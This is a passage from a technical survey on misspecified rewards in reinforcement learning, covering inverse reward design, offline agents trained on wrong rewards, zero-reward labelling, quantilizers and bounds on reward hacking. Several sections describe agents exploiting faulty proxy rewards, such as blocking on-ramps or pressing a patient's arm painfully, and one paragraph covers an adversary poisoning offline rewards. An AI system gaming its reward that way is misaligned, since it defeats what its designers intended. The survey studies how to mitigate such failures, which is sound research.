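Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and the terrain can add to that. Dirt adds nothing, grass adds 0 or −3, and lava adds −10, 0 or 10. All six combinations are equally likely beforehand, and the designer could write any of them. In the training environment, the robot can reach its target by six steps of dirt or three steps of grass, and there is no lava. The designer sets grass to −3, so the robot takes the dirt path, and leaves lava at 0 because they never thought about it.

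At $\beta = 1$, the posterior puts 95% of its probability on −3 for grass, because a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have written a reward that led to the shorter path. The three values for lava stay equally likely because no training path touches lava, so its weight doesn't affect the likelihood.

The robot must then choose between a straight route of four steps, two of them over lava, and a detour of eight steps over dirt.

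| Route | Lava adds −10 | Lava adds 0 | Lava adds 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, over lava | −24 | −4 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
| Detour over dirt | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally goes straight. So does one that maximises the average reward over the posterior, because this is the same as planning with the average weights and ignores how uncertain they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw samples from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best under the least favourable sample. That robot takes the detour, but they acknowledge that it would also detour around a pot of gold.

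The wide spread for lava comes entirely from the prior. If the prior had allowed only −1, 0 and 1, the straight route would have been worth at least −6 and the cautious robot would have crossed. The designer still has to decide how bad an unchecked thing could be, but now does so by choosing the prior instead of a default reward for unchecked states.

### Worst for each step, or for the whole route

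The robot can apply the worst case in two ways. It can look for the single sampled reward that is worst for the whole trajectory, or take the minimum separately at each step:

$$\max_\xi \min_i \theta_i^\top\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_t \min_i \theta_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

The per-step version is more conservative because it can use a different reward at every step. It also worked substantially better in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who suspect this is because the robot has only a limited number of samples. Suppose a route crosses three kinds of unfamiliar terrain, each bad in 10% of samples, independently of the others. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that every kind is bad in at least one sample, but only a 5% chance that all three are ever bad in the same sample.

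As in pessimistic preference learning, the scores have no fixed zero point. Adding a constant to a reward's score for every path leaves its likelihood unchanged but can change the worst case. If we subtract the straight route's value from each column of the table, the straight route scores 0 throughout and the detour scores 16, −4 and −24. The detour now has the lower worst case, so the robot takes the straight route over the lava, even though the two routes rank the same as before under each sampled reward.

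The scores therefore need a common reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references: the robot's starting state, its behaviour in training, and a smooth version of the best score available under each sampled reward. The first two shift every column of the table by the same amount, so the robot keeps to the detour. With the third, it crosses the lava. Training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. The common reference plays the same role as the reference policy in pessimistic preference learning.

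*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) avoids choosing a reference by minimising the largest possible loss across all rewards that fit the feedback. For planning, the loss under each reward is how far a policy falls short of the best one, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change it. But missing the gold then counts as much as hitting the lava. The straight route through the lava can lose at most 16 and the detour can lose 24, so this rule also ranks the lava route above the detour.

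### How this compares with an uncertainty penalty

Suppose the posterior gives the reward in state $s$ a mean of $\bar r(s)$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma(s)$. The lowest of several samples tends to fall below the mean, and it falls further below when the standard deviation is larger or there are more samples. Taking the minimum at each step is therefore much like using $\bar r(s) - \lambda\sigma(s)$ as the reward, where $\lambda$ grows with the number of samples. This has the same form as MOPO's penalised reward, $r - \lambda u$. Here $\sigma(s)$ replaces $u$, and the training environment and the one reward written for it replace the dataset.

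Unlike MOPO's $u$, this spread doesn't shrink as the robot records more transitions, so $\lambda\sigma(s)$ can supply the reward margin $w(s,a)$ that transition data can't. However, the accuracy of this margin is limited by the accuracy of the prior and the model of the designer.

### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

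In the first variant, the robot had a separate feature for lava, as in the example above. The second variant modelled reward hacking. Two sensors reported the same terrain throughout training, but at test time one reported lava as grass and the other reported it as the target. Rewards that rely on either sensor fit the training behaviour equally well, so a cautious robot heads for cells that both sensors identify as the target. In both variants, the robot entered lava less often than one that optimised the proxy reward as written.

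The harder variants had no lava feature. Instead, each terrain type produced random vectors of 50 numbers, with a mean and variance specific to that type. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. The inference worked nearly as well as it did with a lava feature, because rewards that penalised lava-like vectors were as likely as the fitted one and so were included in the worst case.

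Every method did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target, and then rewarded the labels. The literal robot often found a lava cell that the classifier had labelled as a target. Inference also became harder, because it had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that reproduced behaviour based on the labels, and work out its uncertainty. This is a serious weakness because many real systems put a learned classifier between the sensors and the reward.

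The measure favours caution, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planner in a preliminary comparison on the first two variants, so the results on those variants are less independent than the results on the harder ones.

The more recent *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much caution lowers performance, although it infers rewards from demonstrations. It used 100 random grid worlds with 64 cells each, where the expert's demonstrations covered at most 25 cells. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100. With a slow but accurate sampler, planning for the average reward scored 75.4 and planning for the worst 10% of the posterior scored 75.8. With a faster approximation, the scores were 70.8 and 66.9. Caution lowered the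 score little or not at all, but it also helped little in the worst 10% of cases, where the average return rose from 59.9 to 62.1 with the sampler and from 49.0 to 49.7 with the approximation. The truly best policy had a worst-case score of −4.1 because it freely crossed cells the demonstrations had missed.

Bajgar and colleagues' method avoids repeated planning by inferring Q-values first and deriving rewards from them, which let it learn two Atari games from raw pixels. It did about as well on those games as a strong imitation method, but the tests didn't involve cautious planning. The network learns its uncertainty only where it has data, so they recommend adding states from outside the demonstrations.

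### Evidence from more environments

A single training environment leaves many reward weights undetermined, and a robot that is cautious about all of them can end up doing nothing. Several methods therefore collect more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them into one distribution over rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes new environments likely to expose mistakes in the current distribution. In its driving tests, some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

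In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer answers a series of questions. For each one, the designer sees a few candidate rewards and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a training environment. The program then updates its posterior over the true reward as if the designer had written the chosen one. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, extended this to batches of environments and added a cautious planner. The program picks the question with the highest expected information for the whole batch, and the designer answers it separately for each environment. The posterior after one batch becomes the prior for the next.

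In 12-by-12 grid worlds, the single-environment method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. With batches of ten environments, one question was enough, or ten answers in total. With batches of five, it took three to six questions, or 15 to 30 answers. When Liampas had each new batch introduce new features, the method needed about 40 answers to reach the best performance. While the program was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's routes had about half the variance in reward of routes planned for the average.

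The cautious planner earned much less reward than the ordinary one early on, and caught up only once the posterior had nearly converged on the true reward. Of the four versions tested, the best subtracted the variance once from the average reward. Stronger penalties tended to keep the robot near its starting point, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". In an extreme case, a planner might choose an action known to be harmful over one whose reward is uncertain.

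All the answers came from a program that knew the true reward and chose with some randomness. A person would have to judge each candidate from the behaviour it produced, so ten simulated answers may correspond to considerably more human effort.

### A reward that fails in training

Inverse reward design assumes the proxy works in the environment it was written for. If it doesn't, the posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward. Suppose the designer in the earlier example dislikes grass but mistakenly writes 0 for it, and the robot takes the grass path in training. The posterior then puts 99.7% of its probability on the designer not minding grass. A lower $\beta$ makes the posterior less concentrated, but the model still treats the designer's errors as random, although real errors may be systematic.

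Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that four common reward-hacking benchmarks violate this assumption. In the traffic simulator, for example, the cars learn to block the on-ramp in the same simulator where they train. If we treated this behaviour as approved, we would infer that the designer wanted blocked ramps. Their method starts from the proxy reward and learns a correction to it by comparing the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy. Using simulated preferences, it matched or beat the alternatives on all four benchmarks.

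Expert-written rewards can fail in the same way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise rewards, and also examines the rewards built into its test environments. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned over 75% of the built-in reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. The failure was more serious in another task, where a robot scored well at scratching a patient's arm but at one point pressed hard enough to cause severe pain. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites earlier work showing that practitioners struggle to design rewards even for Hungry-Thirsty, a standard test problem.

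### Knowing what the designer had in mind

The training environment in the formula also has to be the one the designer had in mind. If the training map had contained a lava shortcut that nobody noticed, the robot would have crossed it, and the inference would have been that the designer approved of the crossing.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a case where the designer misunderstands the environment. One button leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the designer believes the opposite. Any reward that produces the right behaviour in the designer's mental model therefore produces the wrong behaviour in reality.

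They also tested a modified version of inverse reward design on five kinds of grid world where the simulated designer had slightly wrong beliefs. It violated an average of 0.9 to 6 of the designer's expectations per map, depending on the map's kind and size. But the modified version skipped the posterior and planned with fixed rewards for inferred goals and forbidden states, so these results are little evidence of how well the full method would handle such a designer.

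Finally, the features have to include what matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, a linear reward probably couldn't express what the designer wants. Similarly, suppose the delivery robot's only feature is whether the scanner was triggered. Every sampled reward then gives a dry parcel and a soaked one the same score, so the posterior can be narrow even though every reward in it ignores wetness. If the features do include whether the parcel is wet, and every parcel stayed dry in training, the weight on wetness is undetermined and a cautious robot keeps parcels out of the rain. Adding features makes it less likely that something important is left out, but more situations will then differ from training in some way, and the robot will avoid more of them.

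## Offline agents trained on wrong rewards

Inverse reward design needs a model of the designer to work out where a reward can be trusted. An ordinary offline agent has no such model, but pessimism keeps it near its data, which alone might stop it from exploiting a faulty reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra, Kolobov and Cheng tested this by training about 16,000 agents, many on rewards that were meaningless or the opposite of the true ones. Some of these agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward, but others failed badly.

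### A key and some lava

Li, Misra and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a 5-by-5 grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action, except that staying at the key carries no penalty. The dataset has 100 copies of an episode in which the agent takes the best route to the key and 400 copies of one in which it ends in lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but runs for the full 20 steps if it reaches the key.

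An agent that copies the most common action walks into the lava and scores −1.19. The pessimistic algorithm of Jin and colleagues scores 0.92, the best possible result, whether it is trained on the true reward, zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true reward.

This works because the algorithm gives a very low value to any state with no recorded action, including the lava square, where the recording stops. Suppose that value is −10. The negated reward gives 1 for touching lava, so the lava route scores about −9. The key route scores −0.92 and is the only recorded way to last all 20 steps, so the agent takes it. As with MOReL's absorbing state, the value has to be low enough. At −1, the lava route would score about 0 and the agent would choose it.

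The agents learn where to go from how the recorded episodes end, because whoever collected the data cut the bad ones short. The wrong rewards contain no useful information about where to go.

### Staying in the data as a constraint

The general result replaces the grid with any Markov decision process. Write $\mu$ for the distribution of the data and $\tilde r$ for the reward in the dataset, which may be wrong. Let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 for a pair outside the support of $\mu$ and 0 for a pair inside it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent then approximately solves

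$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c_\mu} = 0$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ and $V^\pi_{c_\mu}$ are the policy's discounted totals of $\tilde r$ and $c_\mu$. In other words, the agent maximises the reward it has among the policies that never leave the data. This is stricter than choosing a recorded action at every step. The copying agent in the grid takes only recorded actions and still ends up in a state from which the data shows no way to continue.

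The proof relies on pessimistic algorithms doing well under every reward that matches $\tilde r$ on the data and takes any value down to some large negative number elsewhere. One of these rewards heavily penalizes every state-action pair outside the data, so a policy that does well under all of them has to avoid such pairs. Li, Misra and colleagues prove that several algorithms, including MOReL and a version of MOPO with a large enough penalty, do well under all of these rewards. Their proofs don't cover conservative Q-learning (CQL) or implicit Q-learning (IQL).

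Staying in the data is only useful if the policies that do so are good. The paper calls this condition positive data bias. Let $J$ be the true return, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\Pi_\delta(\tilde r)$ the set of policies that solve the constrained problem to within $\delta$. A dataset is $1/\varepsilon$-positively biased for a class of rewards $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ if, for every $\delta \ge 0$,

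$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_\delta(\tilde r)}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon+O(\delta)$$

So even the least helpful reward in the class leads to a policy that loses only about $\varepsilon$. If the data covers the best policy and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, the theorem says that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon + O(\iota)$$

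The discounted chance of leaving the data is at most $\iota$, which shrinks as the pessimism and the dataset grow.

Li, Misra and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is "doubly robust", since it needs either a correct reward or positively biased data. Data collected only from the best policy has unlimited positive bias, because an agent can stay within that data only by following the same policy. Data from poor policies can also be positively biased if longer episodes are better, as in the grid. But positive bias is defined in terms of the true return, so designers can't confirm that a dataset has it without knowing something about the true reward.

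### Where wrong rewards did little harm

The experiments used five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI, which the proofs cover, train a policy against a critic optimised to give low value estimates that are consistent with the data. The others were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return and doesn't explicitly maximise anything. The table gives ATAC's D4RL scores, averaged over ten random seeds. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data was collected while training such a policy.

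| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Two-legged walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Two-legged walker, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
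| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The most striking result comes from the medium Hopper data, where ATAC scored higher with the negated reward than with the true one, even though the negated reward penalises the robot for staying upright and moving forward. Its episodes lasted about 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, against an average of 457 in the data. An episode ends when the robot falls, and in this dataset the score is almost proportional to episode length. A policy that stays within the range of the data for as long as possible therefore scores well.

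Some of the agents' success with wrong rewards came from how the researchers prepared the data. For the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and the walker, they removed every transition in which the robot fell. Otherwise, an agent could have fallen and still stayed within the data. When they removed the falls but kept the true reward, ATAC's score on the random Hopper data rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so most of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards on that dataset came from removing the falls.

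They also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward, using the true score. A designer with only a faulty reward couldn't do this.

A similar point applies to the second set of experiments, on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. With the negated reward, ATAC inserted a peg 92% of the time, against 82% with the true reward and 58% for cloning. But the researchers had modified the environment so that an episode ended with a success signal when the arm reached its goal, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. The algorithm treats success as a state that lasts forever, so succeeding is the surest way to stay within what the data covers. Li, Misra and colleagues say that data from the original environment, where every episode has the same length, generally has no positive bias. Cloning also did better on some tasks, such as bin picking, where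 it succeeded 72% of the time, against 41% for ATAC with the true reward.

Shin, Dragan and Brown had already noticed part of this effect in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). When they replaced all the rewards in D4RL datasets with zero or with the dataset's average, many algorithms still did surprisingly well. They concluded that offline algorithms don't need reward information when the data comes only from experts. One algorithm they tested weights the recorded actions by value, as IQL does, and reduces to behavior cloning when every reward is zero.

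### Where they did serious harm

Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, so an agent can stay within the data and still run poorly. On the mix of medium and expert data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but 41.0 with the negated one, well below behavior cloning. The medium data alone averages 40.7, so the agent seems to have picked the weaker of the two recorded policies. It apparently stayed within the data as intended, but this didn't help because the data included a poor policy that scored higher under the wrong reward.

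The medium-replay datasets cause the same problem in a milder form. They contain data from many stages of training, so they include many ways to keep a robot upright, some much slower than others. ATAC scored about half as much when trained on the negated reward as when trained on the true one, but still well above cloning.

CQL did worst on the two-legged walker. On the medium data, it scored 81.4 with the true reward but 2.0 with zeros, 1.2 with random rewards and 14.5 with the negated reward. Its scores fell similarly on the medium-replay data. But the wrong rewards don't explain most of the drop, because with the true reward and no recorded falls, CQL still scored only 2.1 on the medium data and 0.4 on the medium-replay data. Li, Misra and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable without signals that mark the end of an episode. ATAC, however, scored between 72.7 and 76.8 on the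 same medium data with the wrong rewards, so whether a dataset's bias helps depends heavily on the algorithm.

The paper also proposes estimating a dataset's positive bias by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the lowest true return among agents trained on the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give estimates of about 11.8 for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 for the medium and expert HalfCheetah data. The estimate is useful for checking a benchmark, but it again requires the true reward.

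### Broader data raises the best result and worsens the worst

Adding new kinds of behaviour to a dataset enlarges the set of policies that stay within it, which can raise the best true return in the set and lower the worst. Suppose a narrow dataset supports policies with true returns between 60 and 65, and a broader one supports policies with returns between 10 and 95. Moving to the broader dataset raises the attainable return from 65 to 95 if the agent is trained on a correct reward, but lowers the return from 60 to 10 if it is trained on the least helpful one.

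On Hopper, ATAC's score with the true reward rises from 84.8 on the medium data to 101.5 on the more varied medium-replay data, while its score with the negated reward falls from 91.5 to 48.1. PSPI's score rises from 94.5 to 101.4 with the true reward and falls from 89.4 to 31.0 with the negated reward. The datasets differ in more than their breadth, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the changes are in the directions the theory predicts.

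This goes against the usual advice to collect data that is as exploratory as possible. That advice is sound when the reward is correct, but a wrong reward may favour bad behaviours that the extra exploration adds to the data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found a related effect in scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. Training on random schedules had an advantage because they show the outcomes of many alternative actions. The advantage shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched the aim, or when the data lacked complete trajectories.

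Narrow data doesn't protect against bad behaviour if the data itself shows it. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that an offline agent can reproduce social biases in its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward won't easily correct them. If the bias conflicts with what the designers want, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

### Removing unsafe transitions before training

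The theorem suggests that simply deleting the unsafe parts of an agent's data can make the agent safe. If some policy can stay within the remaining data, a pessimistic agent should, with high probability, visit only safe states.

Li, Misra and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which unsafe states incur a cost. They removed every transition with a cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the ordinary reward. An agent counted as safe if its total cost was at most about 34. ATAC was safe on nine datasets, one of them right at the limit, and PSPI was safe on six. The best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset, which had access to the full data and the cost limit, was safe on seven.

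So filtering did about as well as methods designed for the purpose. But it fell well short of what the theory predicts, because the agents still incurred costs after training on data that contained none. In the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The specialised algorithms also did poorly on those tasks, though not as badly. The results are preliminary. The experiments used only three random seeds, and the researchers picked the best settings after seeing the scores.

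The test didn't combine filtering with a wrong reward, the case that matters most for reward hacking. It also assumed that every unsafe transition had a label. Designers who can recognise unwanted behaviour in a log could use this method even if they can't write a reward that penalises it, but they would have to find every kind of unwanted behaviour there.

### Zero rewards for unlabelled data

A wrong reward can also be deliberate. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) considered a learner with a small dataset that includes rewards and a much larger one that doesn't. They gave every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, instead of taking the obvious approach of fitting a reward model to the small dataset and using it to label the large one.

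Suppose a fraction $f(s,a)$ of the records of a state-action pair have reward labels, the rest are given a reward of zero, and the true reward $r(s,a)$ is never negative. The average reward in the data is then $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is too low by $(1-f)\,r$. The ranking of policies can change if $f$ varies, but not if $f$ is the same everywhere, because then all rewards shrink by the same factor. For example, an action worth 1 with labels on half its records appears to be worth 0.5, while an action worth 2 with labels on a tenth of its records appears to be worth 0.2.

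Yu and colleagues' bound on the learned policy's performance includes this term for the bias:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

Here $d^\beta$ is a pair's share of the combined data and $d^\pi$ is the share of time that the learned policy spends on it. The term is large if the policy spends little time on pairs whose rewards are understated by the zero labels. More unlabelled data can increase this bias, but it reduces the sampling error. The bias grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the sampling error in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so zero labels are most useful in long tasks with few labelled records.

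The table compares four ways to use the data. Every row uses 10,000 labelled transitions. The last column uses the true reward for all transitions. In the mazes, a simulated ant robot has to reach a goal.

| Labelled data, unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Learned reward | Zero reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: expert, random | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper: expert, medium | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
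| Medium maze: expert, mixed | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Large maze: expert, mixed | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 50.2 |

Zero labels beat the learned reward in all four cases. In the second row they did worse than ignoring the unlabelled data, but so did the true reward, which suggests that the poorer data caused the loss, not the labels. In a harder case, with medium-quality labelled data and random unlabelled data, zero labels scored 9.9, compared with 28.7 for the labelled data alone and 38.9 for the true reward, so the labels were clearly at fault. Keeping only the unlabelled transitions with high conservative Q-values raised the score to 33.2. Learned rewards sometimes did better than zero labels. On closing a door, for example, they succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 12% for zero labels.

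Yu and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of zero labels to the direction of their errors. A learned reward is too high for some transitions, and the policy learns to favour them. Zero is the minimum reward, so a zero label can only be too low, and the inequality of Buckman and colleagues implies that underestimates are usually less harmful. Giving every unlabelled transition the minimum reward is a crude form of pessimism about rewards.

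A less crude form of pessimism is to learn a reward and subtract a margin for its uncertainty. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) labels the unlabelled data this way and then applies the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. Its bound on the loss has one term that shrinks as the number of labelled trajectories grows and another that shrinks as the number of unlabelled ones grows. More unlabelled data therefore improves the agent's knowledge of the environment but cannot remove the uncertainty about the reward.

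### When the reward is only slightly wrong

A reward in practical use is unlikely to be random or negated. It is more likely to be right about most behaviour and badly wrong about a few cases. Li, Misra and colleagues didn't run experiments on such rewards, but their theory covers one version of the problem. If the proxy is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the true reward at every recorded pair, the data is positively biased with

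$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor of 2 arises because the proxy may overestimate the chosen policy's reward and underestimate the best policy's, each by $\varepsilon_1$ per step. At a discount of 0.99 and $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100, plus the term that shrinks as pessimism increases. The proxy's error outside the data can be much larger than $\varepsilon_1$, but a larger error there requires more pessimism.

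This nearly formalizes what designers would want from confining an agent to trusted states, but the condition has to hold for every recorded pair. If the proxy is wrong by 1 on even 1% of the data, $\varepsilon_1$ is 1 and the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing.

The experiments are weaker evidence about this case than their extreme rewards suggest. A reward of zero gives the agent no reason to prefer one supported policy over another, and random rewards between 0 and 1 give it little reason because they average out to about 0.5 everywhere. The negated reward does give it a strong preference, and the Hopper results with that reward are encouraging about flaws that lie outside the data. If even this reward couldn't make ATAC fall, a subtler one probably couldn't either, at least with the same pessimism. The HalfCheetah results are the better guide to flaws inside the data, and they show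 no protection.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides more direct evidence, because its rewards are imperfect in a realistic way. Since agents can score well on D4RL even with wrong rewards, the researchers collected new robot-arm data from the training histories of online agents. They then fitted reward models to 500 simulated preferences and used them to train IQL. With a standard reward model, success at pressing a button from above fell from 88% with the true reward to 10%, and success at closing a box fell from 93% to 10%, while success at opening a drawer fell only from 100% to 98%. A better method of collecting and fitting the same number of preferences raised success to 67% on the button task and 52% on the box task, so the quality of the reward made a large difference on this varied data. However, IQL is only loosely pessimistic,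 and a stricter algorithm might have done better.

Small reward errors can also do a lot of damage. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied an adversary who can alter the rewards in a dataset by a limited amount. They assumed that a pessimistic agent finds nearly the best policy among those the data supports, so the adversary has to make good supported policies look bad and bad ones look good. Such changes were effective in most of their tests against CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, and did much more damage than flipping the signs of randomly chosen rewards. Ordinary design mistakes aren't adversarial, but optimisation favours whatever the reward overrates. A small error that changes the ranking of supported policies can therefore be worse than a large one that doesn't.

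## Keeping visited states close to those of a trusted policy

The offline agents of the previous section could repeat anything in their data, however rare, so a wrong reward could lead them to the worst behaviour the data contained. A stricter approach starts from a base policy that the designers already trust and limits how much more often the new policy does anything than the base policy does. For value estimates, limits on frequency looked wasteful because they stop an agent from always taking a rare action that the data shows to be good. They make more sense for a faulty reward, because if the base policy seldom reaches the states where the reward is wrong, the limits keep those states rare under the new policy too.

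### Choosing at random from the best fraction

The simplest method of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings and may cause a crash because its goal doesn't penalise crashes. A quantilizer takes a base distribution over strategies, such as those of human traders, ranks them by the proxy reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of seeking the most profitable.

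Write $p(a)$ for the base probability of a strategy and $p_q(a)$ for the quantilizer's. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the base distribution can raise a strategy's probability by at most a factor of $1/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a p_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

If one in 10,000 of the traders' strategies would crash the market, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ causes a crash at most one time in 100. This holds even if all the dangerous strategies rank near the top, and nobody has to know which ones they are.

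Proxy reward rises slowly as $q$ falls. If the traders' profits follow a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67 and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Each tenfold reduction in $q$ multiplies the bound on hidden costs by ten but adds less profit than the one before.

Suppose a proxy can only be too high, and overstates the true score by $k$ on average under the base distribution. A quantilizer takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does, so its true score is at least its proxy score minus $k/q$. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that this is the best available guarantee. A strategy that exceeds the $1/q$ limit for some action could fall short of its proxy score by more than $k/q$, because all of the overstatement might come from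 that action. If an agent does something the base distribution never does, the shortfall has no limit. With continuous actions, this applies to any method that outputs a single action, including those that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations, such as TD3+BC.

The guarantee weakens if the proxy can underrate actions as well as overrate them. The base distribution's average error may then be small only because large underestimates offset large overestimates, and a quantilizer might select only the overrated actions. If the proxy can underrate an action by up to $b$, the quantilizer may lose a further $(1/q - 1)\,b$. Carey proves that if errors in both directions can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

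Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, by training networks to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. In one, the designer wanted the one-legged Hopper to move forward but rewarded its average forward lean. A standard reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the reward-maximising agent on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on Hopper, with $q = 1\%$, or about 38 of 3,835 recorded episodes. On the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few dozen episodes only approximates one.

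Carey ranked whole episodes. Quantilizing separately at each step would weaken the guarantee, because the factors of $1/q$ multiply and a series of small departures can add up to behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.

### When the proxy correlates with the true reward

The quantilizer's bound treats the hidden cost as if an adversary had placed it, ignoring the fact that designers choose proxies that usually work. Laidlaw and colleagues use this fact by requiring a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. This threshold is natural because the designers could have used the base policy instead.

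Let $r$ be the correlation. Write $J(\pi)$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true and proxy reward per step, weighted by its occupancy measure $d^\pi$. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, and let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi, d^{\pi_0})}\right)$$

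for any policy that stays within the support of the base policy. Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence that appeared in CQL, but between occupancy measures instead of action probabilities.

The proof rescales the proxy and true rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, giving $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ respectively. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is $\tilde Z - rZ$, which has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy's occupancy measure to the new policy's changes the average of any function by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The unexplained part can therefore contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the new policy's proxy score, and the rest of the proxy gain has to come from the true reward.

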